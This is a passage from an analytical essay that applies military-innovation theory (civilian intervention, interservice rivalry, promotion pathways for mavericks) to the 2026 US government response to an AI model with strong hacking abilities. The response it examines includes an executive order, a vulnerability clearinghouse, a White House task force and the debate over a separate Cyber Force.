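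Mavericks are the least developed part of Posen's theory. Gallo complains that Posen says little about what they want, or how politicians can protect them once they have defied their own service. Intervention can also fail, as when President Kennedy tried to make the US Army prepare for counterinsurgency in the 1960s. The army gave the task to its Special Forces, a small group outside the mainstream, and otherwise carried on as before. Kennedy also shared control of the army with Congress, which set its budget. Deborah Avant built her own theory on this division of control.

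Of the four civilian interventions that Gallo considers the most significant in the US military over the past century, only Kennedy's aimed to change doctrine. The other three, including the National Security Act of 1947, reorganised the forces. Governments seem to find it easier to reorganise an institution than to change what its people do at work. The political scientist James Q. Wilson suggested a reason, which Gallo cites: outsiders who propose a change see its benefits clearly, but its drawbacks fall on the organisation and look remote from outside. Allies inside the organisation can see both, and Zisk likewise found that intervention works best when civilians build coalitions with officers.

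### Who the civilian is in a civilian agency

The civilians in Posen's account had authority over the armed force, made their careers elsewhere and lacked its expertise. In a cyber agency, people can have some of these characteristics without the others. CISA's director is a political appointee, but also runs the agency and answers for its failures. Its analysts are civilian employees, and some have more in common with engineers at security companies than with other officials.

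It makes more sense to ask who the agency answers to. CISA answers to the president and Congress, with the secretary of homeland security in between. An intervention is an order from one of them that the agency would not have given itself. With this definition, the theory can apply outside the military, although the secretary's position is ambiguous because a secretary can press CISA to change on the president's behalf or protect it as part of the department.

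The NSA needs no such translation, because a senior military officer runs it and civilians oversee it. AI labs need a different one because their principals are their boards and investors, so a president who wants a lab to change has to persuade it or find a law that applies. In the main response to Claude Mythos Preview, the president ordered the agencies to act and invited the companies to participate.

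### Executive Order 14409

The president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, 56 days after Anthropic announced the model. The table shows who had to do what and, like the order, calls the Pentagon the Department of War.

| Responsible | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on National Security Systems | Prioritise the defence of national security systems | 2 July |
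| Secretary of War | Prioritise the defence of the department's own systems | 2 July |
| Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Issue binding directives and guidance; expand AI-enabled defensive services; help agencies, states and infrastructure operators to obtain tools | 2 July |
| Secretary of the Treasury, consulting the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | 2 July |
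| White House budget office | Check whether existing grants could support AI tools that detect flaws | 2 July |
| Federal personnel office | Expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists | 1 August |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA, with others | Create classified tests of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early access | 1 August |
| Attorney General | Prioritise prosecutions for AI-assisted hacking | None |

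Some of these tasks are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a clearinghouse exists, but the Pentagon and the committee only had to take "appropriate and expeditious action" to prioritize their own systems, and neither is likely to admit that it failed to. The order also provided no new money. Its tasks depend on the funds that Congress makes available, and the budget office only had to look for existing grants.

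The early-access framework is the most novel part. A developer could ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model", one with especially strong hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide after consulting other officials, using a threshold based on the classified tests. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Anthropic had chosen the partners for Mythos Preview by itself.

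The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not the public launch, so the government could see a model before anyone else outside the lab. This early access is useful, but the head start is short compared with the four-to-seven-month lag AISI found between closed and open-weight models. Developers can also decline to take part. The president ruled out reading this part of the order as authority to require a licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models.

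### What the order produced

CISA had the clearest instruction and the legal power to carry it out across federal civilian agencies. Its 2026 directive on security updates is the kind of measure the president asked for, but the order may not have caused it, because CISA had issued such directives for years without a presidential deadline. Its advisory on agentic offensive frameworks appeared on 30 November, 181 days after the order, and companies were free to ignore it. The request to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain advanced tools was probably the hardest to meet after CISA's staff cuts.

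The White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 42 days after the order. Under the order, it was to coordinate the search for software flaws so that groups do not duplicate or disrupt one another's work, find and confirm flaws itself, and help decide which patches should come first. SC Media listed its members as the White House, CISA, the Treasury and Defense departments, and open-source software organisations and infrastructure providers that the administration did not name. SC Media also expected Anthropic to join, since the company had promised federal officials early access to some of its threat intelligence.

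Two public databases already catalogued known flaws. The CVE system gives each flaw a standard identifier, and NIST, a government standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database. Stanciuc (2026), in *Gold Eagle*, describes the new clearinghouse of that name as a place to pool flaws, rank them and coordinate fixes. Coordinating fixes would add the most to what the databases do, but it has also drawn the most doubt. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported a month after the launch that experts considered the government's promises overblown, although they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

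That smaller benefit may be worth having. The same tools that find flaws can help to exploit them, and Egypt Independent's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026), a CNN report, described industries racing to catch up with the new models. When a queue is too long to clear, like the one Mythos Preview created, putting the most dangerous flaws first prevents some attacks, but only if the companies that receive the ranking act on it.

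The framework is harder to track. Its deadline passed on 1 August, but officials were still declining to disclose information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). The president had asked for some secrecy, including classified tests and protection of the developers' confidential material. Those requests cover test results and model details, but they do not obviously cover the general terms, such as what a lab agrees to when it joins.

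Posen argues that armed forces hide their plans from the enemy and then discover that secrecy also keeps their own government out. His example is Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and worked hard to keep its war plan from politicians and Pentagon officials. In 2026, by contrast, the administration itself withheld the information from the public and outside experts. The effect on reform is similar, because outsiders cannot judge whether the framework works or whether its authors met their deadline.

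The order's promise of no licensing also looks less firm than its text suggests. Ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argued that the result amounted to licensing in practice.

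### Where the theory fits, and where it does not

Posen would predict this sequence of a shock followed by action from the top. Political leaders acted within two months of the announcement, well before anyone had observed a rise in real attacks. They responded to a change in what an attacker could do, much as British ministers responded to the growth of the German air force before it had bombed Britain. Gold Eagle also follows the pattern Gallo describes in the United States, where presidents and Congress mostly change structures.

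But the evidence that political leaders forced the change is weaker than the order of events suggests. Anthropic had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department before it announced the model, so agency staff may have alerted the White House, which would reverse the direction Posen describes. There is also little sign of the resistance Posen expects. The clearinghouse opened 12 days late, but that delay is not evidence that agencies fought the change.

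One reason may be that the president mostly gave agencies tasks and took little away. The NSA gained the power to decide which models count as dangerous, and an organisation that wants autonomy and resources has no reason to resist that. Resistance would be more likely if the president told CISA to let software isolate infected machines without an analyst's approval, or told the NSA to give up software flaws it wanted to use. The order contains no such instruction, so it has not tested the claim that only outsiders can force painful change.

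Gold Eagle departs more clearly from the theory in having no designated operator. In Posen's account, politicians succeed by backing a particular insider, such as Dowding, who had both a command and a plan. The president told the Treasury secretary to form the clearinghouse but did not say who would run it, and the White House launched it without deciding. A maverick with a good plan for handling thousands of flaws would not have known whose support to seek. Kennedy's experience also suggests that if Gold Eagle remains a separate body with no clear tie to CISA's existing programmes, the agencies can point to it as their response to AI while their own staff work as before.

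The government's lack of power over companies is a more basic problem, because the theory does not cover it. British ministers could order the air force to buy fighters, and it had to obey. A president can give similar orders to federal agencies, but most of the software that needs fixing belongs to private firms, and neither Gold Eagle nor CISA can order them to install a patch. Civilian intervention can therefore explain how quickly the government organises itself, but it explains much less about how quickly the country's networks become safer.

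### What a president should do if Posen is right

If Posen is right, it is a mistake to wait for agencies to reform themselves, or to issue an order and move on. The president would have to choose an official who already wants to change how flaws get fixed, put that person in charge of Gold Eagle, and protect them when other agencies object. The deadline should be for a result, such as the share of dangerous flaws that makers fix within a week of a report, because a deadline to "form a clearinghouse" only sets a date for an announcement.

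Congress would have to provide what an order cannot, including money and any requirement that companies patch. It would need to write such a requirement carefully, because Wilson's warning about remote costs applies strongly here. A legislator who sees the flaw that a quick patch would close may not see the hospital system that a rushed patch could break.

Civilian intervention is limited mainly by political attention, because politicians intervene when they are frightened and their fear fades before an organisation can change. *Exploring the Politics of Military Doctrine* (Fay, 2016) describes how American military leaders responded after the Soviet threat disappeared. They accepted a 25% cut in the size of the forces to avoid deeper change, then stayed united against civilian reformers for more than a decade. More money would not necessarily have helped, since Fay notes that scholars have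 found little evidence that total spending drives innovation. Fay advises civilians to give military leaders fewer chances to unite, and to use the services' competition for resources as a source of new ideas.

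## Rivalry between services and agencies

Fay's advice to treat competition for resources as a source of new ideas belongs to the interservice school of military innovation studies. In Posen's theory, politicians have to push an armed force to change because it would rather stay as it is. Scholars of the interservice school start from the fact that a country usually has several armed services that depend on the same government for missions and money. Fear of losing a mission to another service can push a service's leaders to change more than pressure from a minister does.

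### How competition produces new ideas

Competition starts when two services can both plausibly claim the same mission, often because a new technology offers a new way to carry it out. It also requires unallocated money, since a service that knows its share in advance gains little by winning the argument. Each service then has a reason to offer the government a better idea than its rival's and to point out flaws in the rival's plan. A political leader chooses between them. The losing service still has other missions to protect, so it may improve its own methods too.

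Harvey Sapolsky's main example of the benefits of rivalry is Polaris, the US Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile. In a 1996 essay, summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *Let 'Em Fight*, he argued that the Navy developed Polaris because it feared losing nuclear deterrence entirely to the Air Force. The missile reduced the need for hundreds of vulnerable bombers. Sapolsky also thought rivalry helps politicians choose well, because the Air Force will describe weaknesses that the Navy keeps quiet about, and a politician who disagrees with one service can find allies in another.

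Rivalry explains why the Navy wanted the Polaris mission, but the programme's success also depended on a determined admiral, outside experts and a period of cooperation with the Army. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy*, the Navy had a nuclear role before Polaris, with carrier-based bombers and a cruise missile that submarines had to surface to fire. Admiral Arleigh Burke, who led the Navy from 1955 to 1961, made a submarine-launched ballistic missile his main project. A panel of outside advisers under James Killian reported in 1955 that the country needed a sea-based missile, while some submariners resisted the idea. Burke first shared a missile with the Army, then argued for a separate one in 1956 because the Army's liquid fuel was impractical on a submarine. The Navy deployed Polaris in 1960, three years early.

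Burke expected funds for Polaris from outside the Navy's budget, but the Pentagon's comptroller treated it as one more naval weapon. Between the fiscal years 1956 and 1961, the programme absorbed 97% of the growth in the Navy's budget. The Navy cancelled other missiles to help pay for it, and the active fleet shrank from 967 ships to 812 in three years. Two former Pentagon analysts, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, later argued that cutting Air Force bombers would have been more logical, and blamed the practice of budgeting by service instead of by mission. A service that has to fund a new mission from its own budget has less reason to compete for it, so a leader who wants services to compete must be able to move money between them.

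### Polaris and Trident II

A single success is not enough to show that rivalry caused it, so Cote (1996) compared Polaris with Trident II, a later and more accurate submarine missile, in *The politics of innovative military doctrine*, a doctoral thesis that Sapolsky supervised at MIT. He asked whether each missile changed American nuclear doctrine, and in particular whether it led the Air Force to protect its own nuclear forces better. Protection matters because a force that an enemy can destroy in a surprise attack is a weak deterrent.

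In both cases, the same navy built the same kind of weapon during a large programme of nuclear modernisation, when national leaders feared that a Soviet attack could destroy the Air Force's land-based forces. Both missiles were better than the bombers and land-based missiles of their time. Because the threat, the leaders' anxiety and the quality of the weapon were roughly the same, none of them can easily explain why the outcomes differed.

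In the 1950s the Navy offered Polaris as an alternative to the Air Force's land-based weapons, and the Air Force then made those weapons harder to destroy. By the time of Trident II, cooperation between the two services had become institutionalised. The Navy offered the missile as a complement to land-based forces, and their protection did not improve afterwards. Cote tested two other explanations, conflict between civilians and officers and bargaining inside the Navy, and concluded that relations between the services mattered more than either.

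The comparison does not control for novelty. Polaris was the first missile of its kind, whereas Trident II improved on earlier ones, and a first version might change doctrine even without competition. But the outcome Cote examined was the Air Force's behaviour, and a much better rival missile ought to alarm an air force even if it is not the first. Cote himself found the link between cooperation and stagnation somewhat weaker than the link between competition and change. With two cases, the result is only suggestive.

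Historians also disagree about whether Trident II changed anything. *Why the US Navy went for Hard-Target Counterforce in Trident II* (Spinardi, 1990) describes a major transition inside the Navy. Polaris was hard to find but inaccurate, so it was aimed at Soviet cities. Trident II was accurate enough to be aimed at Soviet nuclear forces instead, a strategy known as counterforce. Cote's and Spinardi's findings are compatible if the Navy was adopting a strategy that the Air Force already favoured. In that case, cooperation did allow change, but of a kind that threatened neither service.

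### When rivalry slows change

Services can end a contest over missions by dividing them. In March 1948 James Forrestal, the first US secretary of defense, met the service chiefs at Key West, Florida, to settle who would do what. That meeting and another at Newport in August gave the Air Force primary responsibility for strategic air warfare and the Navy control of the seas, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Establishment*. The Stimson Center calls the Key West accord a weak compromise that gave each service more or less what it wanted and built redundancy into the American military.

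Agreements like Key West do not always stop innovation. Key West gave the Air Force the main role in strategic bombing, yet the Navy started work on Polaris within a decade. One reason may be that the agreement also gave every service collateral functions, or secondary roles in the others' missions, which left room for a new claim. The accord had a more lasting effect on the broad division of labour, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A New Look at Roles and Missions* describes as essentially the same 60 years later.

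Services can also collude. In 1986 Congress passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act, which strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and promoted "jointness", or cooperation between the services. The services opposed the law at first but later championed it, in Sapolsky's view because a united front stops civilians from playing one service off against another. In *Turf battles*, a 2008 letter to a defence magazine, he wrote that competing services reveal information that jointness suppresses.

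Requiring agreement can have the same effect even when nobody intends it. If every service must consent to a joint plan, each can veto any version that would take away one of its missions, so the approved plan leaves everyone's existing work unchanged.

Rivalry can also do harm. Huntington (1961), in *Interservice Competition and the Political Roles of the Armed Services*, described and questioned the conventional view that competition undermines economy and central control and that the cure is to unify the services. There is evidence for that view. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that turf battles after the Key West conference wasted critical time and money and created new dangers in command and control. An article in Defense One (2025) called for a second Key West conference that would "ruthlessly" suppress the services' attachment to their autonomy. It argued that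 the Marine Corps had changed so much that it could no longer support a major land campaign. A service that reshapes itself to win one mission can drop another that its partners rely on.

### The Army's atomic decade

In the 1950s, the US Army competed hard with the other services and changed a great deal, but many of the changes were mistakes. After the Korean War, President Eisenhower relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation because it seemed cheaper than a large army. The Strategy Bridge's *Marketing Land Power* reports that successive budgets cut the Army from 1.5 million soldiers to 859,000, and that by 1956 the Air Force's budget was nearly twice the Army's. General Maxwell Taylor, who led the Army in the later 1950s, called the period the Army's "Babylonian Captivity".

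The Army responded by trying to show that it also belonged in the nuclear age. Bacevich (1986), in *The Pentomic Era*, describes how the Army redesigned its divisions for an atomic battlefield around units of five, with five platoons to a company and five companies to a battle group. It developed its own rockets and missiles. In 1961 it fielded the Davy Crockett, a weapon resembling a large recoilless rifle that fired a small nuclear warhead 1.25 miles. It also replaced its olive drab uniform and advertised its technology to recruits.

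Bacevich thought many of these answers look flawed in retrospect, although he accepted that adversity had countered complacency. The new division barely counts as an innovation by Grissom's criteria, because it did not make the Army more effective and the Army soon gave it up.

*The Airborne Influence on Atomic Warfare*, a chapter in a Cornell University Press history, puts more weight on people inside the Army. In the 1950s, Army leaders wanted a force light enough to travel entirely by air, and their atomic army closely resembled the airborne units. The two accounts are compatible, since competition with the Air Force explains why the Army wanted a nuclear role so badly and the influence of airborne officers helps explain the form that role took.

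The Army's mistake shows a weakness in the competitive mechanism. Services offer what the decision-maker wants, and Eisenhower wanted nuclear weapons and low costs. Rivalry therefore amplifies the decision-maker's judgement, good or bad. A cyber agency seeking a president's favour in 2026 would be tempted to put AI into everything it offers, even where it needed only more staff.

Network defenders have one advantage over Taylor's army, which could not test its atomic divisions without a nuclear war. A government can hire skilled attackers to test rival agencies' defences within weeks, then fund whichever agency stops more of them.

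### From services to agencies

Civilian agencies overlap at least as much as armed services do. The president's June order, for example, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA a joint task on frontier models. But agencies compete on different terms, because the armed services share one defence budget and answer to one secretary, whereas CISA and the Treasury belong to different departments with separate funds. Laws also define much of what each agency may do. An agency can therefore win a dispute over a mission without gaining the money or legal power to carry it out.

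A turf conflict is easy to mistake for productive competition because both involve several organisations working on one problem. The table lists signs that an outsider could use to tell them apart.

| Sign | Productive competition | Turf conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | Two agencies try different methods on the same problem | One agency blocks or ignores another's trial |
| Proposals | Rival plans reach the president | Each agency protects its own programme |
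| Ownership | The contest ends with a named owner | Several bodies claim to coordinate |
| Expertise | Those who know the problem take part | A rival keeps them out |
| Speed | Agencies launch sooner to get ahead | Agencies wait for one another's consent |

### The task force of October 2026

On 4 October 2026 the president announced an AI task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, who oversees the spy agencies, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates competition and protects consumers. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and former White House AI adviser David Sacks as other members. It does not list the secretary of homeland security, to whom CISA reports.

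The omission matters because the task force is taking on work that CISA already does. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the task force would coordinate the government's engagement with critical infrastructure organisations, AI firms and civil society groups, and that CISA had no visible role. Four weeks later, Geller (2026) noted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was still missing from public discussion of the group, and cited experts who feared that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, an unusual job for an intelligence chief.

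CISA's absence from the announcements suggests exclusion, the clearest sign of a turf conflict, but does not prove it, because an agency can be absent from announcements and still give advice in private. Nobody has shown that a rival agency kept CISA out. The president chose the leaders himself, so the cause may be his own preference.

CISA's weakness may also explain why it does not lead the national effort, but not why it has no visible part in the task force. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, reported in late October that the agency was rebuilding after staffing cuts and had set a year-long schedule for reviewing its capabilities. An agency in that position is a poor candidate to lead, but it can still hold useful information. CISA's staff had been responding to AI-assisted intrusions, and few other bodies could have told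 the task force as much about attacks on civilian agencies.

Outsiders had been arguing for a different arrangement. In August, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covered a report that proposed CISA as the lead agency for protecting AI models and data centres. In September, *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) called for clear accountability in federal AI policy. In Sapolsky's account, the Navy itself fought for the nuclear mission, but there is no public sign that CISA bid for the AI mission.

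Six weeks after the announcement, it was still unclear which agency was responsible for what. On 17 November Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton, asking the task force to bring in CISA and the standards agency NIST (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They also wanted a plan that would assign responsibilities to agencies, set measurable milestones and specify the resources and legal powers needed. Their request suggests that the task force had not yet published such a plan. Meanwhile the Justice Department had formed its own AI task force. It coordinates the department's enforcement work and serves as its main link to the White House group (Dille, 2026), so the two groups divide the work more than they duplicate it.

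The evidence on delay is mixed. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, only 11 days after the announcement. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it then commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force also told AI labs to report incidents. But its main product, a report, is due in early February 2027, about ten months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of task that models can complete would roughly double while the task force worked on the report.

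Interservice theory explains this case mostly by the lack of competition between agencies. The president set up one group to write one report, with no rival plans and no budget for the winner, so no agency had much reason to offer a new idea. The task force may still produce a good plan, but any success would come from its leaders and advisers rather than from competition.

### A separate Cyber Force

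Cyber Command directs US military cyber operations, but the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps recruit and train most of the people and lend them to the command. Some lawmakers and analysts want a separate service, a Cyber Force, to recruit and train them instead.

Supporters of a separate cyber service say that every existing service treats cyber work as secondary. CIMSEC, a forum on maritime security, published an early version of this argument, which observed that the Navy puts ships and aircraft first because it exists to operate them, and that the other services have similar priorities. A separate service would have no mission more important than cyber work, and it could design its recruitment and training around technical skill. In *The US military is not organized for cyber war*, Lonergan and Montgomery (2026) insist that the case for a separate service is not a judgement on Cyber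 Command's performance. They argue that even a well-run command could suffer from the way the military supplies its staff.

The main arguments against a separate cyber force concern cost and disruption. *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion* (Stassis, 2026) reports on an implementation plan from two Washington think tanks, which estimated that the change would cost that sum and take at least one year. In a year, AI task horizons would grow about sixfold at AISI's estimated rate for cyber tasks and tenfold at METR's rate. One year is also probably optimistic. *The Diffusion of Cyber Forces* (Blessing, 2020), a doctoral thesis covering many countries, argues that an armed force's size shapes how it builds cyber units, and treats the United States as a case of incremental change in a large organisation. Washington created Cyber Command in 2010 and only decided to make it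 an independent combatant command in 2017.

A new service would not end duplication either. The CIMSEC article accepted that the other services would need to keep some cyber units for their own operations. As a military organisation, the Cyber Force would also do little directly for the hospitals and local governments that CISA advises.

In June 2026 the proposal narrowly failed in the Senate. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's amendment would have placed the service under the Army (Novelly, 2026, *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate*). It fell short in committee, and lawmakers advanced separate provisions examining Cyber Command's role and resources (Novelly, 2026, *Senate rejects Cyber Force push as debate over cyber structure continues*). The vote left the existing arrangement in place, though supporters can return to the idea in later defence bills.

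Interservice rivalry theory does not clearly favour either side of the debate over creating a Cyber Force. A new service can start a rivalry, as the Air Force did after Congress made it independent in 1947, when fear of losing out to it pushed the Navy to develop Polaris. But a Cyber Force that took over the whole mission would have no competitor inside the military, and it might become as protective of its methods as any other service. Interservice theorists should therefore prefer a Cyber Force that has to compete with cyber units kept by the other services, although opponents can most easily attack that version as wasteful.

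### Running a contest on purpose

Cote concluded that civilian leaders can manipulate competition between services to produce new doctrine. In network defence, the president could choose one measure of success, such as how quickly hospitals are protected after a dangerous flaw is discovered in their software. CISA and the NSA could then try different methods for six months, each with its own group of volunteer hospitals. The president would hold back part of the budget until the trial ended and give it to the agency that did better.

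The senators' letter contains much of this design. It asks for a national "grand challenge" to show that AI-enabled defences can shorten the time from discovery to effective protection, with NIST measuring the speed and reliability of the fixes. Independent measurement would reduce the risk that Bacevich's history illustrates, because an agency could not win just by looking modern. The letter also asks the task force to assign responsibilities. If it does so before the trial, the agencies will have little left to compete for, whereas waiting for the results would let it give each job to an agency that has shown it can do it.

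The agencies would have to share what they learn about attackers even while they compete over how to stop them, because an intruder who has broken into one hospital may try the same method on another the next day. A president would need to make this sharing a condition of competing, since withholding information is the usual way for rivals to gain an advantage.

Sapolsky thought that a very tight budget best encouraged candour and creativity. That may hold for large services, such as the Navy, which had more than 600,000 people on active duty when it built Polaris. It is doubtful for CISA, which has lost staff and would have to take people off urgent work to run a pilot. The president would probably have to pay both agencies to take part. Each would also need a staff member with an idea worth entering and superiors willing to let that person try it.

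## Insiders, mavericks and change from below

Stephen Rosen argued that an officer with a good idea can do little with it unless senior officers change what their service rewards. A president can order a change and a rival service can make it urgent, but promotion boards usually decide who will command the service in twenty years. Those boards consist of officers who rose under the existing system.

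### How senior officers change a service

In *Winning the Next War*, peacetime innovation starts when respected senior officers notice a lasting shift in the conditions their service will fight in. After the First World War, for instance, the US Navy had new commitments in the Pacific and aircraft that could fly from ships. The officers form a new theory of victory, an account of how the service will win future wars, and test it in war games and exercises. They then turn it into critical tasks, the jobs that units must practise if the theory is right, and open a promotion pathway so that young officers who specialise in those tasks can reach senior rank.

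Military innovation tends to fail without a promotion pathway for the officers who practise it. In a 1988 article quoted in USNI Blog's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014), Rosen warns that officers who learn the new way of war can end up in a "dead-end speciality" that does not qualify them to become admirals. A new branch without prospects will struggle to attract ambitious officers, and it will have no admirals to support it when money is short.

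The promotion pathway is also why change takes about a generation. An armed force can't hire an admiral from outside, and an officer usually needs more than twenty years to become one. Rosen dated carrier aviation from 1919, when the Navy's senior advisory board first considered naval aviation, to 1943, when the Pacific Fleet issued a doctrine for fighting with carriers. A pilot who joined at 22 in 1919 would have been 46 in 1943. The technology came much sooner, since the Navy had an experimental carrier, the *Langley*, by 1922.

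### Moffett and Mitchell

In 1921 the Navy created a Bureau of Aeronautics under Rear Admiral William Moffett, who had commanded a battleship. According to USNI Blog, aviators objected to his appointment at first but came to value his skill in the Navy's internal politics. Moffett could explain to other admirals what a carrier was for. He ran the bureau until he died in an airship crash in 1933.

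Moffett needed aviators in senior posts long before his young pilots were old enough to fill them. The Navy therefore trained older officers as aviation observers, in a course that taught them enough about flying to command pilots. Moffett took it himself. In 1926 Congress reserved the command of aircraft carriers for qualified pilots and observers, which gave ambitious captains a reason to qualify. Ernest King earned his pilot's wings at 48 and William Halsey at 52, and both later became five-star admirals.

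Joseph Reeves, another battleship officer who had trained as an observer, worked on daily operations. He drilled the *Langley*'s crew until the ship could operate roughly three times as many aircraft as before. By 1934 he commanded the entire US Fleet, which showed junior pilots that a career in aviation could lead to the top.

Brigadier General Billy Mitchell of the Army's Air Service argued that aircraft had made battleships obsolete and that the country needed a separate air force. In 1921, his bombers sank a captured German battleship in a test. He bypassed his superiors and took his case to newspapers and Congress. In September 1925, after a Navy airship crashed, he publicly accused Army and Navy leaders of criminal negligence. A court-martial convicted him that December, and he resigned a few weeks later.

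Rosen treats Mitchell as a warning about mavericks, who can draw attention to an issue but lack legitimacy among their colleagues and often harden the resistance they are fighting. This seems right about Mitchell's standing in the Army but understates his influence. His accusations prompted President Coolidge to appoint a board on military aviation, and the 1926 law that helped Moffett followed from the same public argument. Mitchell's proposed single air force would also have taken the Navy's aircraft, which gave admirals who disliked Moffett's plans a reason to prefer them to Mitchell's.

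Mitchell's ideas also outlasted his career. An article from Air University (1986) traces the US Air Force's doctrine in early 1965 directly to him. Congress created the independent Air Force in 1947, 22 years after the trial, about as long as carriers took. Henry Arnold, who led the Army's air forces in the Second World War and prepared the way for independence, had supported Mitchell at the trial but stayed in uniform.

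The British experience is better evidence for the promotion pathway. Britain initially led in carriers, and Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* argues that the British, American and Japanese navies had similar technical opportunities but differed in their ability to use them. Between the wars, the Royal Air Force controlled Britain's naval aircraft and influenced the careers of the pilots who flew them, until Thomas Inskip returned control to the navy in 1937. Rosen counts British carrier aviation as a failed innovation because its officers had no lasting route to senior rank. However, Britain also had less money and expected to fight closer to land-based aircraft, so careers may not explain the whole difference.

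Senior officers can also open a pathway without changing how people fight. Drake and McClain (2024), in *Deviance and Innovation*, doubt that leaders can reshape a service as deeply as Rosen suggests. They point to the US Marine Corps, which published a new doctrine, *Warfighting*, in 1989. More than thirty years later, they argue, marines still use its vocabulary but often do not fight as it describes.

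### Three meanings of "maverick"

Posen argues that a maverick matters because politicians can work through one to change a reluctant service. Rosen argues that after those politicians leave office, the maverick's colleagues still control promotions, and younger officers may have learned to avoid the maverick.

Vincent Davis gave a third account in his 1967 study of US Navy innovations. Sloan (1994), in *The Revolution in Military Affairs and the Politics of Innovation*, reports that Davis found an innovation usually had a passionate advocate in the middle ranks. The advocate was seldom the inventor but knew the technology unusually well, and paid little attention to how promoting it might affect his career. Some advocates did well afterwards, but many did not, even when their innovation succeeded.

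The advocates Davis studied usually began by recruiting supporters, which may be why they did better than Mitchell. Sloan also found that a service resists a change less when the change looks like a better way of doing what it already does. Drake and McClain cite a similar claim by Terry Pierce, that successful champions disguise how disruptive their ideas are. This is useful advice for a reformer, but the disguise makes these cases hard for scholars to find.

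Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, and his career is hard to explain with either Posen's or Rosen's theory. Navy boards twice passed him over for promotion to rear admiral, which would normally have ended his career. Members of Congress intervened, the Navy promoted him in 1953, and he stayed on active duty until 1982, at age 82. He produced the first nuclear submarine five years after the Navy decided to pursue nuclear propulsion, according to *Delegate to Innovate*, a report by Clare (2026) for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments.

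Congress rescued Rickover, a maverick whom the Navy was ready to lose, which supports Posen and counts against Sloan's claim that no major US Navy innovation had supported Posen's thesis. But Rickover then made the change last by controlling officers' careers, as Rosen recommends. He personally interviewed the officers who would run nuclear ships, and in the 1960s he was largely responsible for the Navy's move from training generalists to training specialists.

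| Officer | Standing in his service | Main protector | Power over other officers' careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffett | Respected battleship officer | Senior naval leaders | Considerable, as head of the aviation bureau |
| Mitchell | Openly at odds with its leaders | None strong enough | Lost with his post |
| Rickover | Twice refused promotion | Congress | Considerable, through the choice of nuclear officers |

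Clare draws a different lesson from Rickover. He argues that the secretary of defense should name one leader for each innovation, give that leader authority normally spread across many officials, and personally protect them. His examples, which include Polaris and the first intercontinental missiles, each took about five years. They are all successes, so they do not show how often this approach fails. Clare also stops counting when a weapon enters service, whereas Rosen's 24 years run until a navy has learned to fight with it.

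### Change that starts in the field

Rosen, Posen and Clare all focus mainly on people with authority or access to it. Adam Grissom argued that this focus misses much of what armed forces learn, because field units often change their methods before headquarters has a policy. When doctrine does not solve a problem, a unit improvises with the equipment it has, and other units copy what works. Senior officers then make the method official by writing it into manuals, paying for equipment and training recruits to use it.

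Germany's 88-millimetre gun is an example of change from below. The Luftwaffe, the German air force, used it to shoot down aircraft, but its crews in the Spanish Civil War found that it also worked against ground targets. In May 1940, near Arras in France, British heavy tanks withstood the army's standard anti-tank guns, and General Erwin Rommel's division used 88s to help stop them. German units relied on 88s against tanks in North Africa, and by 1942 Germany had mounted a version of the gun in its Tiger tank.

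Politicians did not force this change, and no general began it with a theory of victory. Headquarters played some part, because the crews had armour-piercing shells by 1940. Rosen would probably call it a reform, his word for better performance of an accepted mission, because no branch lost its role. It fits Grissom's criteria for innovation more easily, since it changed how units fought and made them more effective. The dispute over how much innovation starts from below is therefore partly about what counts as innovation.

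Many field improvements never reach the manuals. Drake and McClain cite Frank Hoffman's term "frozen middle" for the level between operational and institutional leaders, where change often stalls. Something similar happened to the gun trucks that Kollars studied.

### Ukraine and the speed of wartime change

Rosen thought that wartime innovation was possible but slow, and often too late to matter. In *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Mykyta Zhuiko, a colonel in Ukraine's armed forces, questions this view. He writes that Ukraine reorganised part of its military around drones in about two years of full-scale war.

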